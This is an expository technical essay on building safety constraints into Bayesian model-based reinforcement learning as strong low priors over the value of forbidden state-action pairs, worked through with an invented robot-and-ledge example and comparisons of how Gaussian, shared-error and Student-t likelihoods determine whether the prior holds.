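# Encoding safety constraints as strong priors over value in Bayesian model-based reinforcement learning

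## The idea and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the control program of a robot, learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward over time. Much of that experience consists of mistakes, and some mistakes are too harmful to make even once. One proposal for avoiding them uses the agent's own estimates of the value of its actions, meaning how good they are. Before learning starts, the designer marks the combinations of situation and action that must never occur and gives the agent a firm belief that each has a very low value. The agent still picks the actions with the highest estimated value, as usual, so it avoids the forbidden ones for as long as it holds that belief.

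### States, actions and value

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, and a reward R(s, a) that may be random. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A state and an action taken in it form a state-action pair, or simply a pair. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

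Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. The value of a pair is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts with that pair and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

If no reward is larger than R_max, no value is larger than R_max/(1 − γ), which is the sum of the geometric series. Values also satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a pair to its immediate reward and the value of the pair that follows:

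Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γQ(s′, π(s′))]

The same equation holds for the optimal policy if the highest-valued action in s′ replaces π(s′). An agent that knows these optimal values can act optimally by following the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value. The proposal depends on this link, because changing which action has the highest value changes what a greedy agent does.

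Consider a robot that has to reach a loading bay. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so ordinary values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A long route to the bay is worth 5. A shortcut runs over a ledge from which the robot could fall and break, and an agent that ignored the danger would put the shortcut at 8. Numbers of about this size arise if, say, the robot earns nothing on the way and 1 per step from its arrival onwards. A bay two steps away is then worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and one seven steps away 0.9⁷ × 10, or about 4.8. With values of 5 and 8, a greedy robot takes the ledge. (The example is invented, and the arithmetic on it comes from no published source.)

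### Learning from imagined experience

A model-free reinforcement learning method estimates values, or a policy, directly from experience. A model-based method first learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, and then uses it to choose actions. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report some evidence that model-based methods get better results from less data, though researchers disagree about how general this is.

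The dynamics model is usually run forward to produce imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states and rewards generated by the model instead of the environment. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, which alternated real steps with updates on imagined ones. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the agent first learns to predict video from actions, then learns a policy and a reward model from recorded data, and finally improves the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts alone, without acting in the environment. Imagined rollouts are appealing for safety because a mistake in one, such as a robot falling off a ledge, does no real damage.

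But a rollout's accuracy depends on the model's accuracy. Timor and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a policy's imagined and real returns in deterministic environments, under a smoothness condition. An error of ε in the learned rewards can add ε/(1 − γ) to the gap, or 10ε at the robot's discount factor. Errors in the dynamics are multiplied by a coefficient that grows as the learned dynamics, the rewards and the policy become more sensitive to small changes of state. The bound held in all 525 test configurations, but it was loose. In the median case, it was about 65 times the actual gap.

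Optimisation makes such errors worse than chance would. The agent settles on behaviour that earns a high return in the model because the model is wrong there, a problem that Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) call model exploitation in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*. A ledge that the robot has never visited is a likely place for this.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

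Bayesian inference is a way of learning about a hidden quantity from data. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe it in four steps. First, we choose a prior, which is a probability distribution expressing what we believe about the hidden quantity before seeing any data. Second, we choose a likelihood, which is a statistical model of how probable each possible observation is for each value of the hidden quantity. Third, we observe the data. Fourth, we multiply the prior by the likelihood and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The result is the posterior, which expresses what we believe after seeing the data.

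Suppose the hidden quantity is the chance that the robot slips on a wet patch of floor. A standard prior for an unknown probability is the Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of slips and safe crossings. A Beta(1, 9) prior has a mean of 10 per cent. After ten crossings without a slip, the posterior is Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 5 per cent. A Beta(10, 90) prior also has a mean of 10 per cent, but the same ten crossings lower it only to about 9 per cent. The second prior is called a strong prior because it has a smaller variance and more evidence is needed to move it.

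In Bayesian reinforcement learning, a designer can place the prior on the parameters of the dynamics model, on the policy or on values. A value prior is a probability distribution over value before the agent sees any data. The agent updates it using rewards or value targets, which are numbers the agent treats as evidence about a value, such as the return of a real or imagined run. The likelihood for value is the probability the agent assigns to those observations, given the true values. Putting a prior on value in an agent that also has a dynamics model is less common, and there are several ways to construct one.

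For the robot, the designer gives every forbidden pair a Gaussian prior with mean −20 and standard deviation 1. An ordinary pair's lowest possible value, 0, is 20 standard deviations above that mean, and the tempting 8 is 28 above. Before it has any data on the ledge, the robot compares the ledge's expected value of −20 with the long route's 5 and takes the long route. Rewards between 0 and 1 can never add up to −20, so the designer is using the number to express how bad a fall would be, not to predict the rewards the robot would otherwise collect.

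The standard deviation of 1 is easy to misread because a learned model has two sorts of uncertainty, which Frauenknecht and colleagues separate. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as an occasional gust of wind pushing the robot sideways, and no amount of data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and vanishes as data accumulate without limit. Their dynamics model is a group of neural networks that each predict the next state as a Gaussian distribution. Each network's predicted spread represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement among the networks represents epistemic uncertainty. They stop imagined rollouts where the disagreement becomes too large. A small one-wheeled robot trained with this method learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional controller.

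The robot's value prior describes only epistemic uncertainty. Returns from crossing the ledge may vary widely from day to day, but the expected return is a single number, and the designer's standard deviation of 1 expresses how confident the designer is about that number. Data can therefore, in principle, weaken the prior's influence. A model-based agent that never steps on the ledge gathers no real experience of it, but its dynamics model can generate thousands of imagined crossings, which an agent that learns only by acting cannot do.

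*Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) counts safety among the advantages of Bayesian methods and attributes it, directly or indirectly, to how they quantify uncertainty. In the proposal here, protection comes instead from where the designer puts the prior's mean and how small its variance is. An agent could therefore estimate its own uncertainty very well and still take the ledge if its prior were in the wrong place.

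### The forbidden region and the states that lead to it

The forbidden region is the set of state-action pairs that the designer says the agent must never visit. Much of the literature forbids states instead. Pairs let the designer specify the constraint more precisely, for example by forbidding a robot to step onto a ledge while still allowing it to stand beside the ledge.

Marking the forbidden region is not enough, because an agent can enter an irrecoverable state, which is outside the region but from which every course of action leads into it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with a car that is so close to a pedestrian, and moving so fast, that it will hit them even if it brakes at once. A car further back can still slow down in time if it looks several steps ahead. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) draws the same distinction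 between failures and states from which every trajectory fails.

When the environment is random, few outcomes are inevitable, so the definition needs a probability. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as viable if some policy keeps the system clear of failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses T and δ. All other states count as lost.

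Designers can usually describe a disaster, but they can seldom list the irrecoverable states, because that requires already knowing the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues therefore ask the designer to specify only the disasters, and assume that disaster follows within a fixed number of steps once the agent enters an irrecoverable state. They rely on the dynamics model to identify those states. If an action is certain to take the robot to a state where its only possible next step is forbidden, the Bellman equation limits the value of that action to at most 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17, even though the designer never marked it. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can still turn back, the action keeps an ordinary value despite the prior.

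### Why put the danger in a prior?

An agent without prior knowledge can learn that a ledge is dangerous only by falling off it. Thomas and colleagues make this point about model-free algorithms, which typically cannot use what an engineer already knows about unsafe states and must violate safety constraints some of the time before they learn to avoid those states. These violations are only a nuisance in a simulated robot, but they are unacceptable when training a real robot or a system that doses insulin. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) used the game Hunt the Wumpus as a test for the same reason. An agent that explores the game's dangerous cave too freely dies permanently, so its initial beliefs matter a great deal.

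The prior could instead describe the dynamics, which also affects safety. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared agents that began with different beliefs about how likely they were to slip into an unsafe state. One agent correctly believed that the chance was 1 per cent on a step when it tried to move away. It regularly visited a cell right next to the unsafe one, because it could accept that risk. An agent whose prior overstated the risk stayed one cell further away. A prior on value lets the designer set the value of the forbidden pair directly, but how close the agent comes to that pair still depends on the dynamics model.

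There is good evidence that advance knowledge of failures, together with a learned model, prevents real accidents. Eisele and colleagues gave their agent a definition of failure and some initial data, then trained it in imagined rollouts to avoid both failures and regions where the model was uncertain. On a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated walking robot, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods, and on the cart it failed at most once per run. But the protection came from a separate filter that corrects the agent's actions, not from a prior. Thomas and colleagues used a reward penalty to keep their agent away from marked states, and got similar or better returns than safe model-free methods with a fraction of the violations.

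Other researchers have tested Bayesian estimates of value without marking a region as unsafe. *Conservative Value Priors* (Valdettaro, Li and Faisal, 2026) gives every state-action pair the same low prior mean, so that a model-free agent learning from a fixed dataset prefers actions whose value the data support. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) computes a posterior over value with a Gaussian likelihood but starts from a flat prior, on the grounds that we generally lack prior information about value that applies across tasks.

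| Work | Marked forbidden region | Low prior over value | Learned dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Yes | No, a penalty in the reward | Yes |
| Eisele and colleagues | Yes | No, a learned safety filter | Yes |
| Valdettaro and colleagues | No | Yes, the same for every pair | No |
| *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* | No | No, a flat prior | Yes |

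No published experiment appears to combine all three, so the evidence concerns only the separate parts. Combining them raises problems that none of these works addresses together. The dynamics model already implies values of its own, so the prior over value needs a clear meaning alongside them. The likelihood for value must not let a thousand imagined crossings, each valued at 8, outweigh the designer's −20. That −20 must be low enough to cancel whatever the robot could earn on its way to the ledge, and the dynamics model must be accurate enough to show which actions lead there. The rule for choosing actions also matters, because an agent that seeks out poorly known state-action pairs may try a forbidden one despite its low expected value. The prior also covers only the dangers that the designer thought to mark.

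## What a prior over value means when the agent also has a model

An agent with a dynamics model already has beliefs about value, whether or not its designer gives it any. If there are finitely many states, and the transition probabilities, the rewards and the policy are all fixed, the Bellman equation becomes a set of linear equations with exactly one solution:

v = (I − γT)⁻¹ r

Here v lists the value of every state, r lists the rewards, T is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The agent's uncertainty about v follows from its uncertainty about T and r. A designer who adds a prior over value gives the agent a second belief about v, which can be inconsistent with the one implied by the model.

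For the robot, the two beliefs disagree completely. Its rewards allow only values between 0 and 10, but the designer's prior, centred on −20, gives that whole range a probability of about 3 in 10⁸⁹. The robot's action depends on which belief its program uses. If it looks up the value of stepping onto the ledge, it finds −20 and stays away, but if it runs the dynamics model forward and adds up the rewards, it gets 8 and steps onto it.

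The designer must also decide which policy the value belongs to. An optimal value of −20 means that even the best behaviour afterwards cannot make up for stepping onto the ledge. A value of −20 under the current policy is a weaker claim that may stop being true when the policy changes.

There are three main ways to make such an agent believe that certain states or actions have low value. The designer can build the danger into the model, put a prior distribution on value and use the Bellman equation as the likelihood, or add a term to the training loss that pulls those values down.

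### Building the danger into the model

In this construction, the designer adds a failure state that the agent can never leave. Every forbidden pair leads there, and the agent pays a penalty c on entering and at every step afterwards. The value of a forbidden pair is then

Q(s, a) = −c − γc − γ²c − … = −c/(1 − γ)

With the robot's discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 2 per step gives a value of −20. If the designer is unsure of the penalty and gives it a Gaussian prior with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, the value is also Gaussian, with mean −20 and standard deviation 1. This is the same value prior as before, but now it follows from a belief about rewards. The agent computes all other values in the usual way, so the danger also lowers the value of actions that lead towards the ledge. The agent's beliefs are coherent because it has only one prior, which is over models.

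Imagined rollouts are harmless here because they are calculated from the agent's beliefs. A crossing imagined with this model ends in the failure state and returns about −20. Rollouts add no evidence of their own, so only real experience should change the model.

If the model treats failure as certain, real experience cannot change that belief, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. The designer can let the agent learn from experience by treating the chance of falling as unknown. Suppose a fall is worth −20, a safe crossing is worth 8, and the chance of falling has a Beta(99, 1) prior. The ledge's expected value starts at about −19.7. It exceeds the long route's value of 5 once the expected chance of falling drops below 3 in 28, which takes 825 real crossings without a fall.

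### From beliefs about models to beliefs about value

When there are more than two possible outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. It has one count for each possible next state, and every observed transition adds 1 to the matching count. In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, first published in 1999, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) gave each state-action pair its own independent Dirichlet prior. They proved that the independence survives every update, so the agent can learn about each pair separately. To get a distribution over value, they sampled complete models from the posterior, solved each one, and collected the optimal values.

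They used these distributions to decide when an unfamiliar action is worth trying. Learning an action's true value helps only if it changes the agent's choice, either because the action turns out better than the current favourite or because the favourite turns out worse than the runner-up. The agent averages the gain from such a change over its beliefs about the action's value, adds the result to the action's expected value as a bonus, and picks the action with the highest total. With a strong low prior, the bonus is too small to make the agent try the action. Even if the robot's prior had a standard deviation of 10, the bonus for trying the ledge would be only about 0.02, far too little to close the gap between −20 and 5.

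Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, also sampled models from a Dirichlet posterior, but evaluated a given policy in each one exactly, with the matrix formula above. A similar formula gives the variance of the return within each model. They then split the total variance of the return G across models M:

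Var(G) = Var_M(E[G | M]) + E_M(Var[G | M])

The first term measures epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty. In the paper's tests on a small grid, the epistemic part shrank as the dataset grew. The compute needed for the matrix calculation rises with the cube of the number of states, so the method suits problems with up to about a thousand states.

Their largest application shows how much the prior on the dynamics matters. It recommended treatments for sepsis using MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database, with patients' conditions grouped into 752 states and treatments into 25 actions. Recovery earned a reward of 1 and death 0, and with a discount factor of 0.999 the value of a state was roughly the patient's chance of survival. Valdettaro and Faisal first gave every next state the same prior count of 0.072, which fitted the data best. Over 752 states, that adds up to about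 54 imaginary observations for each state-action pair. If a treatment had been followed by death all five times that doctors tried it, about 91 per cent of the probability would still lie on outcomes that had never followed it. (This calculation uses the paper's figures but does not appear in the paper.) Valdettaro and Faisal found a state in which the agent favoured a rarely tried treatment for this reason, with a value they considered unreasonable.

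They fixed the problem with a pessimistic prior. For each state and treatment, they allowed only the next states that appeared in the records, plus death, and gave each a prior count of 1. In the resulting model, a treatment followed only by five deaths leads to death with certainty, while one followed by five recoveries still has a 1 in 7 chance of death. Under this model, their policy raised the estimated chance of survival by 2.1 per cent on average, and by 17.8 per cent in the state that gained most, compared with a policy computed from raw transition frequencies. These estimates come from the same model used to optimise the policy, so they are weak evidence about real patients. Valdettaro and Faisal also name sensitivity to the prior as a key limitation.

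This is the closest worked example of using a prior to build danger into a model. It applies the same pessimism to every treatment, whereas a designer with a forbidden region would put a large prior count on the failure state only for the state-action pairs in that region.

For a greedy agent, uncertainty about the model can also make the best fixed policy random, even though a single known model always has an optimal policy without randomness. In an example from the same paper, a gambler pays 1 for every step spent in a casino. The game is equally likely to always pay out 10 or always lose, and the gambler's policy cannot depend on past results. Leaving at once is worth −1. Always playing is worth about −46 on average, because a gambler facing the losing game never leaves. Playing with probability 0.69 is better than both, at about 1.34.

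So far, information has passed only from models to values. Jorge, Eriksson and colleagues (2020), in *Inferential Induction*, showed that it must also pass the other way. They compute the distribution of the value function V at step i from its distribution at step i + 1:

P(Vᵢ | Vᵢ₊₁, D) = ∫ P(Vᵢ | Vᵢ₊₁, μ) dP(μ | Vᵢ₊₁, D)

Here μ is a model and D is the data. Once the model is known, the Bellman equation gives each value from the next. The last term is the probability of a model given both the data and the later values. It differs from the probability given the data alone because the values of states also provide information about the environment. If the ledge has a very low value, models in which the robot often falls become more likely. Jorge and colleagues therefore weight each sampled model by how closely its simulated returns match the sampled values. Without the weights, they argue,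 the calculation amounts to assuming that the average model is true, and the uncertainty about which values belong with which model eventually disappears.

Suppose the value prior lies outside the range of the models. The robot draws a value of −20 for the ledge and compares it with two models, one in which a crossing returns 0 and one in which it returns 8. With a Gaussian weight of standard deviation 1, the first model gets e¹⁹² times the weight of the second, even though its return is also far from −20. The value prior would therefore distort the robot's beliefs about how the world works. To accommodate a value of −20, the models need to include a failure state or something equally bad.

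Jorge and colleagues also describe, but did not implement, a version in which the designer specifies how likely each model is given the values. It would suit someone who starts with a belief about value, but it rules out the standard priors over models. They tested the weighted version on several small problems, including a grid where each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 50 and falling into lava gives -50. It performed about as well as two established methods that sample models from a posterior, and better than two that approximate value distributions without a model. They call the results preliminary. The agent had no warning about the lava, so the experiment tests the inference method but not how well a prior could protect the agent.

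### Putting the prior on value itself

A designer can instead start from value. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, put a prior on the optimal values and rearrange the Bellman equation so that it predicts rewards:

E[R(s, a)] = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. For any proposed set of values, and known transition probabilities, the right-hand side is a prediction of the mean reward. The likelihood measures how well the predictions match the observed rewards r. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation ε, the posterior is

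P(Q | data) ∝ P(Q) × ∏ N(r; Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s′, a′)], ε²)

where N(r; m, ε²) is the Gaussian density at r with mean m. Guo and colleagues work without discounting, on tasks that end at a goal. If rewards are random, ε describes real noise. If they are not, ε is an artificial tolerance that makes the posterior easier to sample from, and should be as small as practical.

This likelihood can leave the actual values undetermined, as one of the paper's examples shows. An agent is in a state with two actions, each with a reward of −1. One action leaves it where it is and the other ends the task, so the true optimal values are −2 for staying and −1 for leaving. If the agent has only tried staying, it can work out that leaving is worth 1 more than staying, but only the prior determines what either is worth. The value of a forbidden state-action pair that the agent hasn't tried likewise depends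 on the prior, which is what the designer wants.

But the Bellman equation links the values of neighbouring pairs, so a prior on one can change the estimate of the other. Suppose the robot takes a step that earns nothing and leads to a spot where the ledge is the only way on. The value of that step must be 0.9 times the value of the ledge. If the step's prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes it as strong as the ledge's prior, the ledge's expected value rises from −20 to −8.6, even though the robot has never stepped on it. If the standard deviation is 5 instead, the ledge's expected value rises only to −19.2. So the prior on a forbidden pair must be strong compared with the priors on the pairs that lead to it.

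Making every prior strong would cause errors elsewhere. Guo and colleagues analyse a choice between two routes when every value has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later, while the other gives nothing immediately and a reward of 2 later. Their formula implies that if ε is larger than σ, the agent picks the worse route more than half the time, even after seeing every reward.

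The beliefs in this construction are coherent as long as the agent has no separate belief about rewards. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues combine a prior on value with a Dirichlet prior on transitions, and together these determine the mean rewards. For the robot, the far side of the ledge is one step from the loading bay and has a value of 9. If stepping onto the ledge has a value of −20, the reward for that step must be −20 − 0.9 × 9 = −28.1. The value prior is therefore equivalent to a one-off penalty of 28.1. If the robot also learns a reward model that predicts 0 for the step, its beliefs contradict each other again.

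Many Bayesian methods use a likelihood that takes less computation, based on bootstrapping. They add the observed reward to the agent's current estimate of the next pair's discounted value, and treat the sum as a noisy measurement of the true value. Guo and colleagues object that this likelihood changes whenever the estimate does, so the posterior has no consistent meaning. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, argue that such methods do compute a posterior, but over the Bellman operator, the rule that turns a guess about the next values into a reward plus a discounted next value. In such an agent, the designer's −20 would describe the result of one update from the current estimate, not the long-run value of the ledge.

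### Adding a term to the training loss

The easiest construction to program is an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. If y is a value target and m is the low value that the designer wants, the loss is

Σ (y − Q(s, a))²/(2σ²) + Σ (Q(s, a) − m)²/(2τ²)

The first sum covers all the value targets and the second covers the forbidden pairs. If the targets are independent measurements of value with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the whole expression is the negative logarithm of a posterior, apart from a constant. The second sum corresponds to a Gaussian prior with mean m and standard deviation τ. Fellows and colleagues derive the same form for their posterior, a squared error plus a term from the prior, and prove that the prior's effect vanishes as the amount of data goes to infinity. Training finds the most probable values but doesn't measure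 their uncertainty.

The loss term does not make the agent's beliefs coherent, because it changes the values but not the dynamics or reward models. A planner that uses only those models is therefore unaffected by it. If the same models also supply value targets of 8 for the ledge, training converges to a value between 8 and −20 that matches neither belief.

Programs often minimise the average squared error instead of the sum, which breaks the link with Bayesian inference. Suppose the targets for a single pair average 8 and the loss is the average squared error plus λ(Q + 20)². The best value of Q is (8 − 20λ)/(1 + λ), or −6 when λ is 1, whether there are ten targets or ten million. Unlike a fixed prior, the λ term acts as a prior that grows stronger with every new target. A safety engineer may want this, but it means that no amount of evidence can overturn the prior.

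### Why a low starting value is not enough

It is tempting to skip all this and simply start the forbidden values at −20 before ordinary training. The trouble with this shows up in Q-learning, a standard method that moves each value a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, compared the choice of starting values with potential-based reward shaping. In shaping, the designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds an extra reward to every transition:

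F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had proved in 1999 that these extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. In the robot example, suppose the ledge has a potential of −20 and every other state has 0. Stepping onto the ledge adds a reward of 0.9 × −20 = −18. Stepping off it one step later adds a reward of 20, which is worth 18 after discounting, so the value of the shortcut doesn't change.

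Wiewiora considered two learners with the same experiences. One receives the shaping rewards and starts from values Q₀, while the other receives no extra rewards and starts from Q₀ + Φ. The potentials enter the first learner's error through its rewards and the second learner's error through its values. The two errors are equal at the first update and, by induction, at every later one. The learners' values therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that depends only on differences between action values, such as the greedy policy, makes the same choices for both learners. Shaping cannot change which policy is optimal, so the starting values cannot change it either.

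The theorem covers potentials on states, while a forbidden region consists of state-action pairs. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) describes an extension to pairs, but the original optimal policy can still be recovered from the shaped values. The equivalence also requires identical experiences. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls these conditions "unrealistically strict" and points to evidence that some forms of shaping speed up model-based learners. Starting values can affect learning along the way. Wiewiora notes that values set too low can make the search for a goal exponentially slow, which is a good reason to lower only the values of forbidden pairs.

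A low starting value fades faster the more often the agent updates it. If α is 0.1 and every target for the ledge is 8, the value after n updates is 8 − 28 × 0.9ⁿ, which passes the long route's value of 5 at the 22nd update. An agent that learns only by acting might never make those updates, but a model-based agent can make all 22 by simulating experience with its model before it takes a step.

A prior term in a summed loss lasts longer, because it remains part of what training minimises. Repeated training on the same targets does not weaken it, but adding new targets does. A penalty in the reward model does not fade while it stays there. Every imagined crossing includes the penalty, so more training brings the ledge's value closer to the low number. Unlike a shaping reward, the penalty is not cancelled when the robot steps off the ledge, so it can change which route is optimal.

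## How the likelihood for value decides whether the prior holds

The more weight the likelihood for value gives each new value target, the fewer targets it takes to override the prior. Depending on what the likelihood assumes about the errors in imagined rollouts, a prior of −20 can give way after a few dozen rollouts or hold after any number of them.

### How many targets overturn a Gaussian prior

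Suppose the designer gives the value Q of a forbidden pair a Gaussian prior with mean m and standard deviation τ. The agent then receives n value targets with average ȳ. Its likelihood treats each target as the true value plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior density proportional to

exp(−(Q − m)²/(2τ²) − n(Q − ȳ)²/(2σ²))

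The exponent is quadratic in Q, so the posterior is also Gaussian. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives its mean:

posterior mean = (m/τ² + nȳ/σ²)/(1/τ² + n/σ²)

Precision is the reciprocal of variance. The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the target mean, weighted by precision, and the posterior precision is the sum 1/τ² + n/σ².

The robot's prior for the ledge has mean −20 and standard deviation 1, so its precision is 1. If imagined crossings return 8 and the assumed noise has standard deviation 2, each target has a precision of 1/4. One target raises the ledge's expected value to −14.4, ten raise it to 0, and 34 raise it to 5.05, just above the long route's 5. A greedy robot then takes the ledge, confident in a new belief with a standard deviation of only 0.32.

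A tighter prior lasts longer. With a standard deviation of 0.1, its precision is 100 and the ledge's value passes 5 after 3,334 targets. In general, the number of targets must exceed

(5 + 20)/(8 − 5) × σ²/τ²

The number of targets needed to overturn the prior depends on σ and τ only through their ratio. If a programmer lowers the assumed noise from 2 to 0.2, perhaps to speed up learning elsewhere, 34 targets are again enough to overturn the tighter prior.

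A noise level of 2 is also too low for a ledge that is sometimes fatal. If a crossing is worth 8 when it succeeds and −20 when the robot falls, and the robot falls 10 per cent of the time, the standard deviation of the outcome is 28 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 8.4. With that noise level, the original prior lasts for nearly 590 targets instead of 33.

### Rollouts from one model share its error

These counts assume that errors in different targets are independent. This may be reasonable for real crossings, but imagined crossings all come from the same dynamics model. If the model wrongly predicts firm ground where the ledge is crumbling, every rollout contains the same error.

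The likelihood can allow for this by splitting the error of target i into two parts:

yᵢ = Q + b + eᵢ

The error b is the same in every rollout, while eᵢ varies independently between rollouts. If b has standard deviation s, the average of n targets has an error variance of s² + σ²/n, so more rollouts reduce only the second term.

Suppose s is 2. However many rollouts the robot runs, the posterior mean never rises above

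(−20 + 8/4)/(1 + 1/4) = −14.4

An unlimited number of imagined crossings therefore carries no more weight than one independent target with a noise level of 2. For the value to rise past 5, the robot would have to assume that the shared error has a standard deviation below about 0.35, on a ledge it has never visited.

The effect is well known in decision analysis. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. When the errors are jointly Gaussian, the upper limits on the combined precision tend to be remarkably low.

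Timor and colleagues prove a similar result for REINFORCE, a method that uses sampled rollouts to estimate how a change in the policy would affect its return. If the rewards contain independent noise with mean zero, the estimate is still right on average, and averaging over K rollouts shrinks the extra variance in proportion to 1/K. A systematic error in the rewards usually adds a bias that more rollouts cannot reduce.

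How large should s be? *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) derives the uncertainty in a value from the posterior over dynamics models. Under two assumptions, the posterior variance U of a pair's value obeys a recursion that resembles the Bellman equation:

U(s, a) = γ²u(s, a) + γ²E[U(s′, a′)]

The local uncertainty u is the variance of the next value under the average model, minus the average variance within each possible model. It measures how much of the spread comes from not knowing which model is right. The equation does not include the number of rollouts. At the robot's discount factor of 0.9, a local uncertainty of 0.94 at every step would make U equal to 4, matching the standard deviation of 2 used above.

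In practice, the agent often has to estimate this uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infoprop, which stops a rollout when too much information about the real trajectory has been lost to that disagreement. Infoprop also removes the randomness due to disagreement from the predictions, and it allowed much longer rollouts than earlier methods on standard simulated robots. If the rollout stops at the ledge, it supplies no target there, so the prior doesn't change. But Infoprop assumes that the ensemble has negligible bias wherever rollouts continue. If every network predicts firm ground at the ledge, there is no disagreement to detect, so Infoprop doesn't stop the rollout.

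More imagined data cannot reveal such a bias, because the targets depend only on the sum Q + b. *Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) describes the same problem when scientists fit a simulator to measurements. Ignoring the gap between the simulator and reality can make estimates biased and overconfident. Including the gap improves predictions within the range of the data, but it recovers the true parameters only if the prior on the gap is realistic. The designer therefore needs two priors, one for the value of the ledge and one for the model's error there.

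### When the prior and the targets conflict

The value of −14.4 is safe but hard to believe. It is 5.6 standard deviations above the designer's mean, and it implies that the model overestimates the ledge by 22.4, more than 11 times the standard deviation assigned to that error. The Gaussian update produces this value because it divides the gap of 28 between the designer's mean and the model's estimate in proportion to their variances.

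*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of work on conflicts between sources of information, such as a prior and data. In Gaussian models, the posterior is typically a compromise between the sources. With heavy-tailed distributions, which give extreme values more probability, the posterior usually follows one source, and the other loses some or all of its influence as the conflict grows.

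A common heavy-tailed choice is the Student-t distribution, whose tails become heavier as a parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, gets smaller. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to Q measures how hard a target y pulls on the value. For the two likelihoods, the pull is

Gaussian: (y − Q)/σ²

Student-t: (ν + 1)(y − Q)/(νσ² + (y − Q)²)

The Gaussian pull keeps growing with distance, while the Student-t pull peaks and then falls towards zero. A target of 8 is 28 away from the robot's prior mean. With σ = 2, the Gaussian pull at that distance is 28/4 = 7, while the Student-t pull with 3 degrees of freedom is 112/796, or about 0.14. The Student-t likelihood weakens ordinary learning much less. For a pair with an estimated value of 5 and a target of 8, the Gaussian pull is 0.75 and the Student-t pull is 0.57.

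The difference is large when there are a few stray targets, but not when many targets agree. The table gives the most probable value of the ledge after repeated targets of 8, starting from the prior with mean −20 and standard deviation 1.

| Number of targets | Gaussian, independent errors | Gaussian, with a shared error | Student-t, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14.4 | −16.9 | −19.9 |
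| 10 | 0.0 | −14.8 | −18.5 |
| 34 | 5.1 | −14.5 | −14.0 |
| 50 | 5.9 | −14.5 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | −14.4 | 7.9 |

With the Student-t likelihood, the prior abruptly stops holding somewhere between 45 and 50 targets. If the errors are independent, 50 outliers that agree are less plausible than a mistaken prior. So heavy tails alone hardly help against a model that can repeat the same error a thousand times.

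They work much better on the shared error. If b has a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and scale 2, even an unlimited number of imagined crossings raises the ledge's most probable value only to −19.9. The agent concludes that its model is badly wrong about the ledge, as the designer would want.

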